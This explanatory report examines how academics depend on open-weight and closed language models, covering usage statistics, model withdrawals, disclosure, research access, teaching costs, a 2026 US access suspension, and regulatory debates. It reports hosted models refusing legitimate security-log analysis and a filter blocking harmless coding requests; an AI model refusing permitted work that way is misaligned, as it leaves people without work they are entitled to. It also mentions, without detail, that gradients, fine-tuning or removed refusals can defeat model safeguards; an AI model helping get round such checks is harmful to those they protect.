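For several years Meta was the main supplier of open-weight models to researchers. Its models appear in 15,126 of the papers in Dong and colleagues' dataset, compared with 8,788 for Alibaba's and 3,815 for DeepSeek's. These totals include all the years when Llama had few rivals, and Dunivin's figures for the first half of 2026 are very different.

| Model family | Developer | Weights | Share of single-family papers, 2026 | Share of multi-family papers, 2026 |
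|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI | Closed | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Mostly open | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | Meta | Open | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini | Google | Closed | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude | Anthropic | Closed | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Open | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | Mostly open | 0.8% | 12.1% |

Llama's share of single-family papers peaked at 12.0 per cent in 2025. Its share of multi-family papers peaked in 2024, at 58.7 per cent. The share of Mistral, the main European family, has also fallen. Recent American releases have not offset these declines. Google's open-weight Gemma accounted for 1.9 per cent of single-family papers in 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS for 0.7 per cent, although GPT-OSS came out only in August 2025 and papers take time to appear. Chinese developers supplied about 60 per cent of the open-weight models that single-family papers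 used.

The models that developers build from official releases show the same pattern. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) traced the descendants of two pairs of similar models on a public leaderboard. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had 287 descendants, while Qwen 2 with 7 billion had 33. In the later pair, with 3 billion parameters each, Qwen 2.5 had 207 and Llama 3.2 had 55. This is only supporting evidence, because the two pairs differ in size as well as age, and hobbyists and companies made some of the descendants.

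Dunivin's data cannot show why researchers switched, but price, performance, language coverage and ease of access could all have contributed. According to Jin and colleagues, Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight Qwen 2.5 models in 2024, which made it easier to find one that suited a particular project or GPU. Dunivin argues that the growth in open-weight use reflects competition between developers more than any new commitment to open science among researchers.

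Academics switched from mainly using Meta's models to mainly using Alibaba's within about two years, so they depend less on either company than the usage figures might suggest. But they could only switch because another company was giving away good models. If Alibaba stopped, or if a government banned models by country of origin, they would need a third supplier, and no Western model family comes close to Qwen in popularity in the 2026 figures.

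### Researchers with and without Chinese affiliations

Use of Qwen varies greatly by country. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimated that in 2026 a single-family paper whose first or last author worked at a Chinese institution had a 37.1 per cent chance of using a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2 per cent for a paper with no apparent link to China. There was no such gap for other open-weight models, which had estimated rates of 15.0 per cent for Chinese-affiliated papers and 18.5 per cent for unlinked papers. A stronger preference for openness at Chinese institutions therefore seems unlikely to explain the difference, since it should also have led their researchers to use more Llama and Mistral.

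In total, about 52 per cent of Chinese-affiliated papers used an open-weight model, compared with about 28 per cent of papers with no link to China. Most researchers outside China who rely on a single model family still choose a closed one, but their use of Chinese open-weight models has grown quickly, from 0.3 per cent in 2023, and now makes up a third of their open-weight use.

Missing data make the size of the gap uncertain. Dunivin could identify an author's country for 77 per cent of all single-family papers, but for only about 40 per cent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. In the papers with country data, open-weight use in 2026 was 35.8 per cent rather than 44.0 per cent. The estimates therefore probably understate how much researchers use Chinese models, and the true gap could be wider or narrower.

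Jin and colleagues came to a different conclusion. They searched preprint titles and abstracts for mentions of five open model families and found that American and Chinese researchers engaged with Chinese models at broadly similar rates. They took this as a sign that scientists choose models for their usefulness and availability, regardless of national origin. James Evans of the University of Chicago, a senior author on the team, is also a part-time visiting researcher at Google.

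The two results conflict less than they appear to. A psychologist who uses Qwen to sort survey answers may not mention it in the abstract, whereas someone who writes a paper about Qwen almost certainly will. Jin and colleagues' method therefore finds mostly specialist research on the models themselves, and it counts mentions whether or not a paper used the model. They also measured each country's share of a model's mentions, while Dunivin measured how likely a paper from each group was to use the model. Dunivin's method is the better guide to what researchers use. The difference between countries does seem smaller among specialists, though. In the language-processing papers that Dong and colleagues studied, 68 per cent of Chinese papers and about 56 per cent of American ones used an open-weight model, although these figures cover models from all countries.

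Counts like these rely on authors naming the models they use. Jin and colleagues found that American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, even though researchers at American companies discuss the Chinese models in their papers. They suspect that legal review and political caution keep those names out of patents. Academics have had less reason to hide which models they use, but the counts would become less reliable if that changed.

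### Closed models that companies have withdrawn

Researchers who use closed models depend on the company to keep them running. Companies usually "deprecate" a model, meaning they announce that they will withdraw it, before they shut it down. Dong and colleagues checked the models used in their sample of papers against the official schedules of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Of the papers that used these companies' closed models, 71.6 per cent had used at least one that was deprecated by 24 June 2026, and 34.3 per cent had used at least one that had been shut down by then. The number of papers with a deprecated model nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026.

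Once a model is shut down, nobody can repeat the experiment through an official service. The 34.3 per cent figure somewhat overstates the problem, because it includes a paper that compared ten models even if nine of them still work. In 1,348 papers, about 7 per cent of the total, every closed model they used from the three companies had been shut down.

Vague reporting makes these figures less certain. Only 14 per cent of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version. Where authors wrote only "GPT-4", the team used the retirement dates of the whole model line, which could count a paper as affected when its version was still available. The team also excluded more than a quarter of mentions because it could not match them to any dated release. Dong and colleagues therefore regard their totals as minimums. That is probably right for the number of affected papers, but less clearly right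 for the percentages.

Papers that use open-weight models can also be hard to repeat, even though a downloaded model has no retirement date. Nearly a fifth of the open-weight mentions left out the model's size, so a reader would not know which file to download.

### Published methods

Academics also need to know how companies build models. A published training method can save a research group months of trial and error, and a description of the training data can help the group judge whether a model has learned a skill or was trained on the test questions.

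Nobody has measured researchers' dependence on methods at the scale of the model counts. Dong and colleagues excluded methods from their lists of models, including LoRA, a popular technique for fine-tuning with fewer computing resources. Miller and colleagues' sample gives some idea of how methods spread. In 2022 university researchers published an algorithm that let GPT-2 process long texts with less memory, and at least seven other papers in the sample used it. Stanford researchers had earlier used GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, a way to adapt a model while leaving most of its weights unchanged, and their work has more than 4,000 citations. Academics thus produce many of the methods they use, but they often need a company's model to test them.

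*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on their disclosure of 100 items of information. Most companies reported how their main models performed on tests of ability and risk, though often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Companies revealed least about their training data, the compute they used and what happened after release. None adequately reported how much the training data overlapped with the test questions, which makes high scores difficult for academics to interpret.

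The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of this fall may be due to the new items and companies added to the index. Six of the 13 companies also did not submit their own reports, so the team scored them on information it gathered itself. One of them was Mistral, whose score fell the most. But some companies did stop disclosing information they had once provided. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the compute, energy and carbon emissions behind its main model in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

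Companies that publish their models' weights may still disclose little about their methods. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which supply many of the models that academics use, averaged 30 on the index, below the average for all companies. IBM and AI21 Labs, two less popular open-weight developers, averaged 81. The index also covers matters such as energy use and customer data, so a company with a low score may still have published a useful training method. Even so, researchers who want both a popular model and a full account of how it was made will usually have to compromise. None of the eight model families that Miller and colleagues studied came with its pre-training data. OLMo and BLOOM did, but they are less widely used.

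The leading companies also appear to be publishing fewer papers. The Information reported in June 2026 that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was urging academics to publish more open research in response to such cutbacks. A count of the companies' papers over time would be better evidence of the size of the cutbacks than one entrepreneur's campaign.

Older data show that companies and universities differ in what they release. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new machine-learning models. All-academic teams released their code 81 per cent of the time. Teams were less likely to release code the more industry authors they had, and the estimated rate for all-industry teams was about 49 per cent.

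This sample is small and ends in 2021. It also includes only work that companies chose to publish, so it would miss any method a company kept completely secret. Besiroglu and colleagues mention that companies have reasons to publish, such as attracting staff, impressing investors and preventing rivals from patenting the same idea. Those reasons weaken when a method gives a company a commercial advantage, which is also when academics are most likely to want it.

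## What do researchers and teachers get from weights that a company's service does not give?

A company's service is enough for research that needs only a model's answers. Researchers need more if they want to see how a model reached an answer, alter the model, return to the same version years later or use it on data that must stay on site. Companies could meet some of these needs by giving more access through their services than they do now. Others require the weights, and a few also require the training data.

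### What each kind of work requires

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) divides access to a language model into five kinds: getting outputs from it, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and knowing how the developer made it. The table builds on that list and gives the least access each use requires, whether or not any company offers it.

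| Use | What the researcher has to do | Least access that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Testing how well a model answers questions | Send prompts and record the replies | Ordinary API |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | Submit examples for the company to train on | API with fine-tuning |
| Measuring how likely a model is to write a given sentence | See the probability of every possible next token | Structured access |
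| Reading internal activity | Record the numbers that the model computes between input and output | Structured access |
| Computing gradients | Work out how a small change to each weight would affect the output | Structured access |
| Changing the weights | Edit them, or train them towards a goal of the researcher's own | Structured access for an experiment, open weights to keep or publish the result |
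| Keeping a fixed version | Run exactly the same model years later | Open weights |
| Processing confidential data locally | Run the model on the institution's own computers | Open weights |
| Comparing training checkpoints | Load copies that the developer saved at different points in training | Structured access to the saved copies, or a fully open model |
| Tracing behaviour to its origin in training | Search the training data, and ideally retrain without some of it | Fully open training data and code |

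Where the table lists structured access as the minimum, most academics in practice need open weights, because companies rarely offer anything between an API and the weights themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outsiders often get only an API, and only at the developer's discretion. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this black-box access. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access covers everything, including gradients and fine-tuning.

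Even organisations that test models for dangerous abilities often see only a model's inputs and outputs. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A doctoral student is unlikely to get a year of access when a government institute gets only days.

Companies have commercial and security reasons for caution. Charnock and colleagues point out that the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and design, and that an attacker could use fine-tuning access to learn how to bypass its safeguards. They think technical and legal protections could probably manage these risks, though some of the technical tools are still inefficient or awkward to use.

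### Looking inside a model and changing it

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers into another, and the last list determines how likely each possible next word is. Interpretability researchers read the lists in between, called activations, to find out how the model arrived at its output.

In a class exercise at Northeastern University, students ask a model such as Llama 2 to translate the French word "trois" into Chinese. They then use the logit lens, a method that converts the activations at each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. An English word in the middle layers would suggest that the model translates into English first. An API returns only the Chinese character, so students could not determine this by prompting alone.

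A pattern in the activations may have no effect on the answer, so researchers also change the activations. Bucknall and Trager describe ablation, which sets part of a model's activity to zero or to its average, and path patching, which copies activity from one prompt into the processing of another. If the answer changes, that part of the model probably helped produce the original answer. Gradients show how a small change in each weight would make an output more or less likely. Training algorithms use them to adjust the weights, and safety testers can use them to search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards.

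None of these experiments requires the researcher to have a copy of the weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared service that hosts large open-weight models and lets researchers inspect and alter their internals remotely. AI companies could in principle offer the same for closed models, but the NDIF team didn't need any company's cooperation because the weights were already public. The paper also shows that public weights aren't always enough, because very large models are expensive and complicated to host. Its survey of machine-learning papers found a growing gap in research on the internals of such models.

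Lasting changes to a model are harder to provide remotely. A company could let an outsider retrain its model on the company's own computers, but the outsider could not then do what the *s1* team did and publish the new weights for others to test.

### Confidential data and refused requests

Hospitals and social scientists hold records that they may not be free to send to a company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) both list local processing as a benefit of open weights. Some of Tse's co-authors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so they have a commercial interest in open weights. However, this benefit follows directly from how the models run, since a hospital that runs a model on its own computer need not send patient notes anywhere else.

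Closed services often come with conditions on data. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company keeps customer data from Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Under those terms, a research group whose ethics approval forbids outside storage could not use Fable 5 on its interview transcripts. Renting an open-weight model from a cloud company wouldn't help, because the transcripts would still leave the university.

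Services also refuse some legitimate work. In *The moats are still shallow but the stakes are much higher*, Swift (2026) describes how the platform Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026. Its defenders gave thousands of log entries from the attack to hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the analysis. The defenders completed it with a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines. A university group that studies malware could have the same problem.

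### When a closed model can support a scientific conclusion

Michaelov and colleagues offer a framework for deciding when a closed model is good enough for research. They describe three problems with closed models, and how much each matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

A company can update a model without changing its name. On one test of identifying prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions. Companies can also retire models, and have already retired many that researchers have used. A provider could solve both problems by letting users choose an exact version and promising to keep it available, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that did. Downloaded weights stay the same, although differences in hardware and software can still affect the results.

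A service may combine the language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. Researchers who see only the final answer can't tell which part produced it, which is known as the credit assignment problem. For example, when a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, a different model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Users get a notice, so researchers can discard those answers. But in June 2026 Anthropic introduced a filter that blocks harmless coding requests more often. The same coding test could therefore give different scores before and after the change, even if the underlying model was identical.

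The information restriction problem is that a service may return too little information for the test a researcher wants to run. In one example from Michaelov and colleagues, a researcher tests whether a model's writing is consistent with the physical world. Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with something. "Leaves" would be unusual but would work, while "water" is impossible. The researcher compares the probabilities of the two words to see whether the model distinguishes between them.

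Suppose the model gives "clothes" a probability of 30 per cent, "leaves" 1 per cent and "water" 0.01 per cent. "Leaves" is then a hundred times as likely as "water", which is some evidence that the model has learned what can fill a sweater. A service that returns only text would usually produce "clothes" or another common word. Even if the researcher repeated the prompt, "water" would appear only about once in 10,000 replies. The company may also adjust the probabilities in ways it does not disclose.

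Asking the model directly which word makes more sense is a different test, and it could make closed models look better than they are. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence from a similar problem in grammar that direct questions favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

Despite all three problems, Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for some research. A closed model can prove that a system is able to do a certain task, since one success is enough. They also accept using one to produce solutions that people can check separately, such as mathematical proofs, and to study how products such as ChatGPT affect their users. They would accept a closed model for measuring its performance, comparing it with others or explaining its behaviour from the outside only if the company fixed the relevant problems. They consider closed models inadequate for any study of internal mechanisms.

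The framework is persuasive for claims about language models, but it covers only part of the research that uses them. A historian who transcribes letters with GPT and checks a sample by hand is drawing conclusions about the letters, and those conclusions are reliable because of the checks. Many papers that use a single closed model are probably like this.

There is also the practical objection that a repeatable result about an open-weight model may not answer a question about the closed model that millions of people use. Michaelov and colleagues reply that nobody should take claims about a closed model's performance at face value without evidence that the researcher dealt with these problems. The warning is fair, but a test with a recorded date still shows how the product behaved on that day, which may be what a doctor or regulator needs to know.

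### What the weights leave out

Researchers can rarely tell from the weights whether a model has learned a skill or was trained on the test questions. Michaelov and colleagues treat this uncertainty as one of the main reasons open weights do not guarantee a reliable conclusion.

One safety researcher told Bucknall and Trager that a worrying behaviour was hard to interpret without the training data, because the model might have copied it from the data or generalised it from something else. Copying would call for cleaner data, while generalisation would suggest that the training method has unintended effects.

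Missing information about training has also led researchers to explain a model's behaviour incorrectly. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to training with human feedback. After publication, credible sources told the author that the company had not trained the model that way. The model was closed, but the same mistake could happen with an open-weight model if the developer doesn't publish how it was trained.

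To study how an ability develops, a researcher needs checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saves during training. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM come with checkpoints as well as training data and code. A researcher can find roughly when one of these models acquired an ability, then look at the data it had been trained on by that point. Stronger conclusions may need several training runs that differ only in their random starting point, so that the researcher can tell a real effect from chance.

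Tse and colleagues, who favour open release in many cases, acknowledge that no one can reproduce a model's training from its weights alone. Most universities could not afford to repeat the training anyway, but searching the training data is much cheaper, and a company could permit it without publishing anything. Bucknall and Trager suggest letting researchers make a limited number of queries to check whether a particular passage is in the dataset.

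### Why safety researchers need weights

Researchers who study the dangers of AI often use open-weight models heavily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that these models are easier to study for safety research, and that users can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists safety and security research among the clear benefits of open-weight models.

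Weights let researchers study a model's internal activity. They hope to find more reliable signs there of how it will behave, because good behaviour in a test doesn't prove that it will behave well elsewhere. A model's refusals can also hide what it is capable of, so testers may need to remove them. A team that wants to build a model whose safeguards survive malicious fine-tuning has to test it by fine-tuning it maliciously, which requires the same access that an attacker would want.

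Bucknall and Trager collected 66 AI safety papers in April 2023 and recorded how the researchers accessed the models. Of the 18 academic papers, ten used downloadable models, five used an API, two used a mixture and one used a model built by the researchers or their institution. Company researchers studied their own employer's models in 26 of their 37 papers. None of the 44 papers on interpretability or alignment (making models behave as people intend) relied on an API alone.

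The sample is small and old. It also started from the publications of five AI companies and research organisations, so it probably overstates industry's share of the field. But the link between type of research and type of access is unlikely to have changed much, because researchers still can't read a model's activations through an ordinary API.

Bucknall and Trager also interviewed twelve researchers. Seven, all mainly academics, said access often determined which projects they pursued. Some had dropped projects because the models they could download were too weak. One wanted to know how a model keeps track of a word after a user gives it a label such as "x". GPT-4 did this easily, but the best downloadable models struggled, and the researcher wondered whether it was worth explaining the mechanism of an ability that a model barely had.

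That complaint is weaker in 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. Cost is still an obstacle.

A researcher can worry about open release and also depend on it. Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-wrote Charnock and colleagues' study of how to test models for dangerous abilities and advised Tse and colleagues on managing the risks of open-weight models. Research on either subject is easier with weights to experiment on. One reason Connor Leahy gave for releasing capable models, quoted by Bucknall and Trager, was that some important safety research "can only be done with access to large, pretrained models".

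Leahy's argument shows that researchers need access to models, which does not require public release. They could study a dangerous model on the company's own computers, and existing open-weight models would still serve for many questions. But the company would then choose who studies its product. *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap in access between outside safety researchers and company employees may widen. Safety researchers therefore have a stake in some form of openness even if they favour strict limits on what companies publish.

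### Teaching with open and closed models

Northeastern's translation exercise requires no programming. It is part of a spring 2026 course in which teams made up of a doctoral student from another field and computer scientists study how language models represent that field's concepts. Northeastern University (2026) expects the teams to aim for publishable papers. A course like this would be nearly impossible with current closed services, because the students have to read and alter the model's activations.

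Other lessons, such as how to write a good prompt, need only an API, and a closed service is a cheap and simple way to teach them. *Educating future engineers about LLMs* (2026) describes a workshop of about 70 minutes in which students wrote prompts for two closed Gemini models. The 494 prompts the organisers collected cost about $23 in total, or 5 cents each. Nearly all of that was for text one model generated while reasoning.

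Courses that use GPUs cost more, though still less than many textbooks. *GPU Programming for AI Workflow Development on AWS SageMaker* (2025) describes a course in which each student used about 40 to 45 hours of rented Amazon computing, which cost roughly $50 to $60 a semester. Students could request more, up to $100, but none did. The course taught GPU programming, so a class on language models might have different needs. But one GPU cost about $1.26 an hour, which would make exercises on a small open-weight model affordable for many departments.

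Universities can also save money by running models themselves, though the amount depends heavily on which closed model is used for comparison. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026) describes an assistant for a large mathematics class that ran on the university's own GPUs. It estimates that the system was about 56 times as cost-effective as GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro at November 2025 prices. But GPT-5 nano, a much smaller closed model, cost the same as the university's system for input and less than three times as much for output. The estimate also assumes an internal price of $0.37 an hour for an A100, which may not cover all of the university's costs.

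The City University of New York has about 225,000 students working towards degrees on 25 campuses. In July 2026 the CUNY AI Lab, which provides AI tools to the university, compared the prices and test scores of eight models.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Graduate-level science questions | Software-engineering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | $30.00 | 93.6 | 58.6 |
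| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | 93.6 | 69.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | $15.00 | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | $12.00 | 94.3 | 54.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | 91.2 | 62.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | $4.40 | 86.2 | 58.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | $3.49 | 90.5 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $0.87 | 90.1 | 55.4 |

If 1,000 students each used a million output tokens in a term, the total cost would be $30,000 with GPT-5.5, $4,400 with GLM-5.2 and $870 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. This comparison leaves out the smaller, cheaper models that closed developers also sell, and it doesn't account for differences in how many tokens each model needs for the same task. Still, the open-weight models were much cheaper than the leading closed ones and scored nearly as well, or in some cases better.

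The CUNY AI Lab buys access to these models from Amazon, Cloudflare and OpenRouter rather than running them on its own hardware, and one of its applications still used Claude in July. Because several companies can host the same published weights, the lab can change provider without changing model. Open weights therefore give CUNY lower prices and more choice, but its students' data still go to outside companies.

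### The June 2026 suspension of foreign access

In June 2026 a US government directive showed how suddenly researchers can lose access to a closed model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 was for a small number of partners working on cybersecurity. On 12 June Anthropic received the directive, an export control order that barred foreign nationals from both.

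The directive applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. As written, it would have barred a foreign doctoral student at an American university. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same software flaws, though it had an interest in getting its product back on sale. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned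 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, including for foreign partners.

Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports a similar case soon afterwards, in which each customer needed official approval before using GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's latest model. The company had accepted this condition.

Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, of Queensland University of Technology, wrote in *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* that researchers and clinicians had lost the models "with no warning and no backup plan". They called for Australia to have nationally governed AI built on open foundations, and gave the Swiss model Apertus as an example. In August Swift, a senior lecturer at the Australian National University, advised universities to keep a capable model ready to run on their own infrastructure.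 Swift expected students and early-career researchers to be the most likely to miss out on the best closed models.

Others wanted access to the closed models restored. The *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026), dated 13 June, urged the Australian government to seek an exemption for allies. It was presented as an appeal from experts, researchers and citizens, but listed only one signatory, a trainee psychiatrist.

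What universities buy is better evidence of how worried they are than these few people's opinions. Smith (2026), in *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don’t Need AI Lock-In*, reports that UNSW Sydney is providing ChatGPT Edu, a closed service, to more than 80,000 students and staff. The university is also developing a system that would let them use several models. UNSW evidently still considers closed models worth having but doesn't want to rely on one supplier.

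For most research projects, 19 days without the newest model would have been a nuisance, and anyone using an older Claude model could have carried on. A study that needed the same model throughout would have been harmed more. For example, a team that had started a six-week trial of a Fable 5 tutor on 10 June would have lost nearly three weeks, then resumed with a different filter. A copy of an open-weight model on the university's own machines would have avoided both problems. A copy on rented machines might not have, because the government could also give orders to the American companies that host it.

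## What have academics said about restricting open release?

Academics have argued publicly about open release since at least 2023, when European legislators were drafting rules for large AI models. The dispute moved to Washington and California in 2024 and resumed in 2026 over Chinese models. Professors have signed letters on both sides. Defenders of open release usually mentioned the needs of research, but fewer argued that the risks were small or unproven.

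### Two letters on the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for AI according to how risky it is. According to Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), the early drafts from the European Commission and national governments did not treat open-source AI as a separate category. LAION, a German non-profit that builds open datasets and models, feared that rules written for large companies would make open research impossible, and on 28 April 2023 it published a letter, which it introduced in *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023).

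LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* asked legislators to exempt open-source models, where appropriate, from rules meant for closed services. It also called for requirements that match a model's actual risk, and for public supercomputers on which researchers could study large open models. Of the 27 people who signed by name, 25 listed a university or research institute. Some also had commercial posts. Wil van der Aalst, for example, was a professor at RWTH Aachen University and chief scientist at the software company Celonis. The German AI Association, which represents more than 400 companies, also supported the letter.

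The letter's signatories warned that overly broad rules could limit academic freedom by preventing European researchers from studying important models. They wanted researchers to test the "highest-risk systems" in public facilities with strong security, but they did not say whether anyone should then release the weights.

In September, a second letter, LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023), went further and urged the EU to regulate what people do with AI, not the underlying models. It argued that openness makes AI more secure, as it has done for the Linux operating system, because many people can find and fix faults. It also argued that other scientists need open models to check published results. The nine board members of ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers, signed it, as did several doctoral students and Yann LeCun, who listed himself as both chief AI scientist at Facebook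 and a professor at New York University.

The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with a partial exemption for open models. Developers who publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This is closer to the request in the April letter for rules in proportion to risk than to the request in the September letter to leave models alone.

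### Two comments to a US inquiry

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study powerful models with public weights. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), asked for public comments the following February. NTIA counted 332, while Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the total as 362. Prominent academics signed two of the comments, both dated 27 March 2024. These two show how people with similar expertise can start from different questions, though they cannot represent academic opinion as a whole.

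Researchers, mainly from Stanford and Princeton, wrote the comment that Stanford HAI (2024) published. Its 21 signatories, who wrote in a personal capacity, included Percy Liang of Stanford, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, and Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, the non-profit that developed the Pythia models.

A group of researchers asked the government to focus on marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists, and set out a way to assess it. Assessors should identify a specific threat, find out what attackers and defenders can already do, and look for evidence that an open model makes matters worse. They should then ask how well society could adapt, and state any assumptions. When the group applied this method to published studies of seven dangers, including phishing, cyberattacks and biological threats, it found a complete case for only one, the production of child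 sexual abuse material.

In its own preliminary assessments, the group found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. It rated the risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, partly because defenders can use the same tools. That rating applied to the models of early 2024, which were far weaker than those of 2026.

The signatories thought the evidence on the other five dangers was too limited for a decisive recommendation, but they did not conclude that those dangers were minor. They also thought that any substantial requirements for developers should rest on substantial evidence, which in practice puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

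They also argued that several kinds of research on interpretability, security and safety require weights, and that weights help scientists reproduce each other's results. They presented these as benefits to science and society and did not mention what their own laboratories would lose if release were restricted. They acknowledged that some safety research also requires training data and checkpoints.

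Twenty-three people from universities, companies and non-profits signed the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024). They worried that a danger might come to light after release, when the developer could no longer withdraw the model. They recommended "precautionary friction", meaning short delays and tests in proportion to the risk, and opposed wholesale restrictions. Where full release was not possible, they wanted the government to try structured access and staged release, in which a developer makes a model available gradually.

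Much of the working group's comment was about how to set a threshold. It distinguished what a regulator wants to measure, such as a model's capability, from the metric used as a proxy for it, the value that triggers action, and the action itself. Biden's order set its threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. The working group considered compute insufficient by itself, citing Stable Diffusion 2, an image model that took much less compute to train than many language models but still posed risks. The group mentioned research among the benefits of openness, particularly in medicine and climate science, but did not discuss its academic members' own needs.

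Alondra Nelson, Marietje Schaake and Rishi Bommasani signed both comments. These positions are consistent, because a person can oppose restrictions until there is evidence of danger and also want the tests that would produce that evidence.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) followed in July. It adopted the marginal-risk approach and concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were necessary or that they never would be. NTIA recommended monitoring the risks and preparing to act if they grew, so developers could continue publishing. But it acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model.

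### The fight over California's SB 1047

Academics disagreed most openly over SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models, take reasonable precautions against disasters such as mass casualties or major cyberattacks, and be able to shut down any model still under their control.

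Wiener had tried to protect open models. According to TIME, he said in July that the bill had already changed in response to criticism from the open-source community. Carnegie Endowment (2024) mentions amendments that limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", and a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. A project such as *s1*, which fine-tuned a model for a few tens of dollars, would have fallen far below that threshold.

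Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, opposed the bill in Fortune on 6 August. *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* (Li, 2024) made the most explicit appeal to universities' needs in the dispute. Li called open-source development "vital to academia" and asked how universities could train the next generation of AI leaders without suitable models and data. She argued that the shutdown rule, or "kill switch", would make people reluctant to build on models that might later disappear, and she predicted "a death knell to academic AI".

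Li conceded that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but said this could change if governments invested more in university research. The article criticised the bill for ignoring bias and deepfakes, and didn't estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

The journalist Garrison Lovely reports in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that a congressional letter and a statement by Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, prominently cited Li's article. Lovely also points out that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Li's article did not mention the start-up. Andreessen Horowitz had urged NTIA to be wary of general claims about the risks of open models.

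Two academics replied that Li had misread the bill. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wrote in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the latest version's shutdown rule didn't apply to open models that had left the original developer's control. He added that companies able to spend $100 million on training were not the "little tech" that Li wanted to protect. Bengio (2024), also in Fortune, wrote that the bill's drafters had created this exception so that open-source developers could comply. Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had helped place Bengio's article.

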